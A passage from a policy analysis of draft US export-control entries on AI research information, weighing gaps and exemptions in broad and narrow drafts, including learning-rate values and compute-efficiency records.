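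The broad draft also leaves a gap for the learning-rate values, the most useful part of the attribution table. A file containing only those values would be a training recipe rather than information about the speed, cost, automation or efficiency of research, so the company could arguably email it to a foreign rival without a license under this entry. BIS could close the gap by adding the narrow draft, but it would then be relying on that draft to control the information that most directly helps a rival build a better model.

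The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could try to repair the broad draft as it repaired the intrusion-software control. It could exempt financial reports, ordinary business dealings, and information for evaluators and regulators. Its November 2026 rule on data centers similarly exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because they don't pose the same security threat. If BIS also restored the exclusion for published information, the remaining control would mainly cover figures that a company shares with foreigners in confidence for a purpose that isn't exempt. Companies seldom give rivals such figures anyway, and the rule would still depend on a doubtful reading of ECRA.

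The efficiency series is the best candidate for a rule between the two drafts. BIS could list unpublished records of how much computing power a company's methods need to reach a fixed score, limit the entry to companies with very large models, and let them share the records with evaluators and regulators. BIS could reasonably argue that these records are technology because they come from technical tests of particular models. But the benefit would be modest, because a company could still publish the series whenever it liked, and foreign researchers could still estimate the pace of progress by testing each new model it released.
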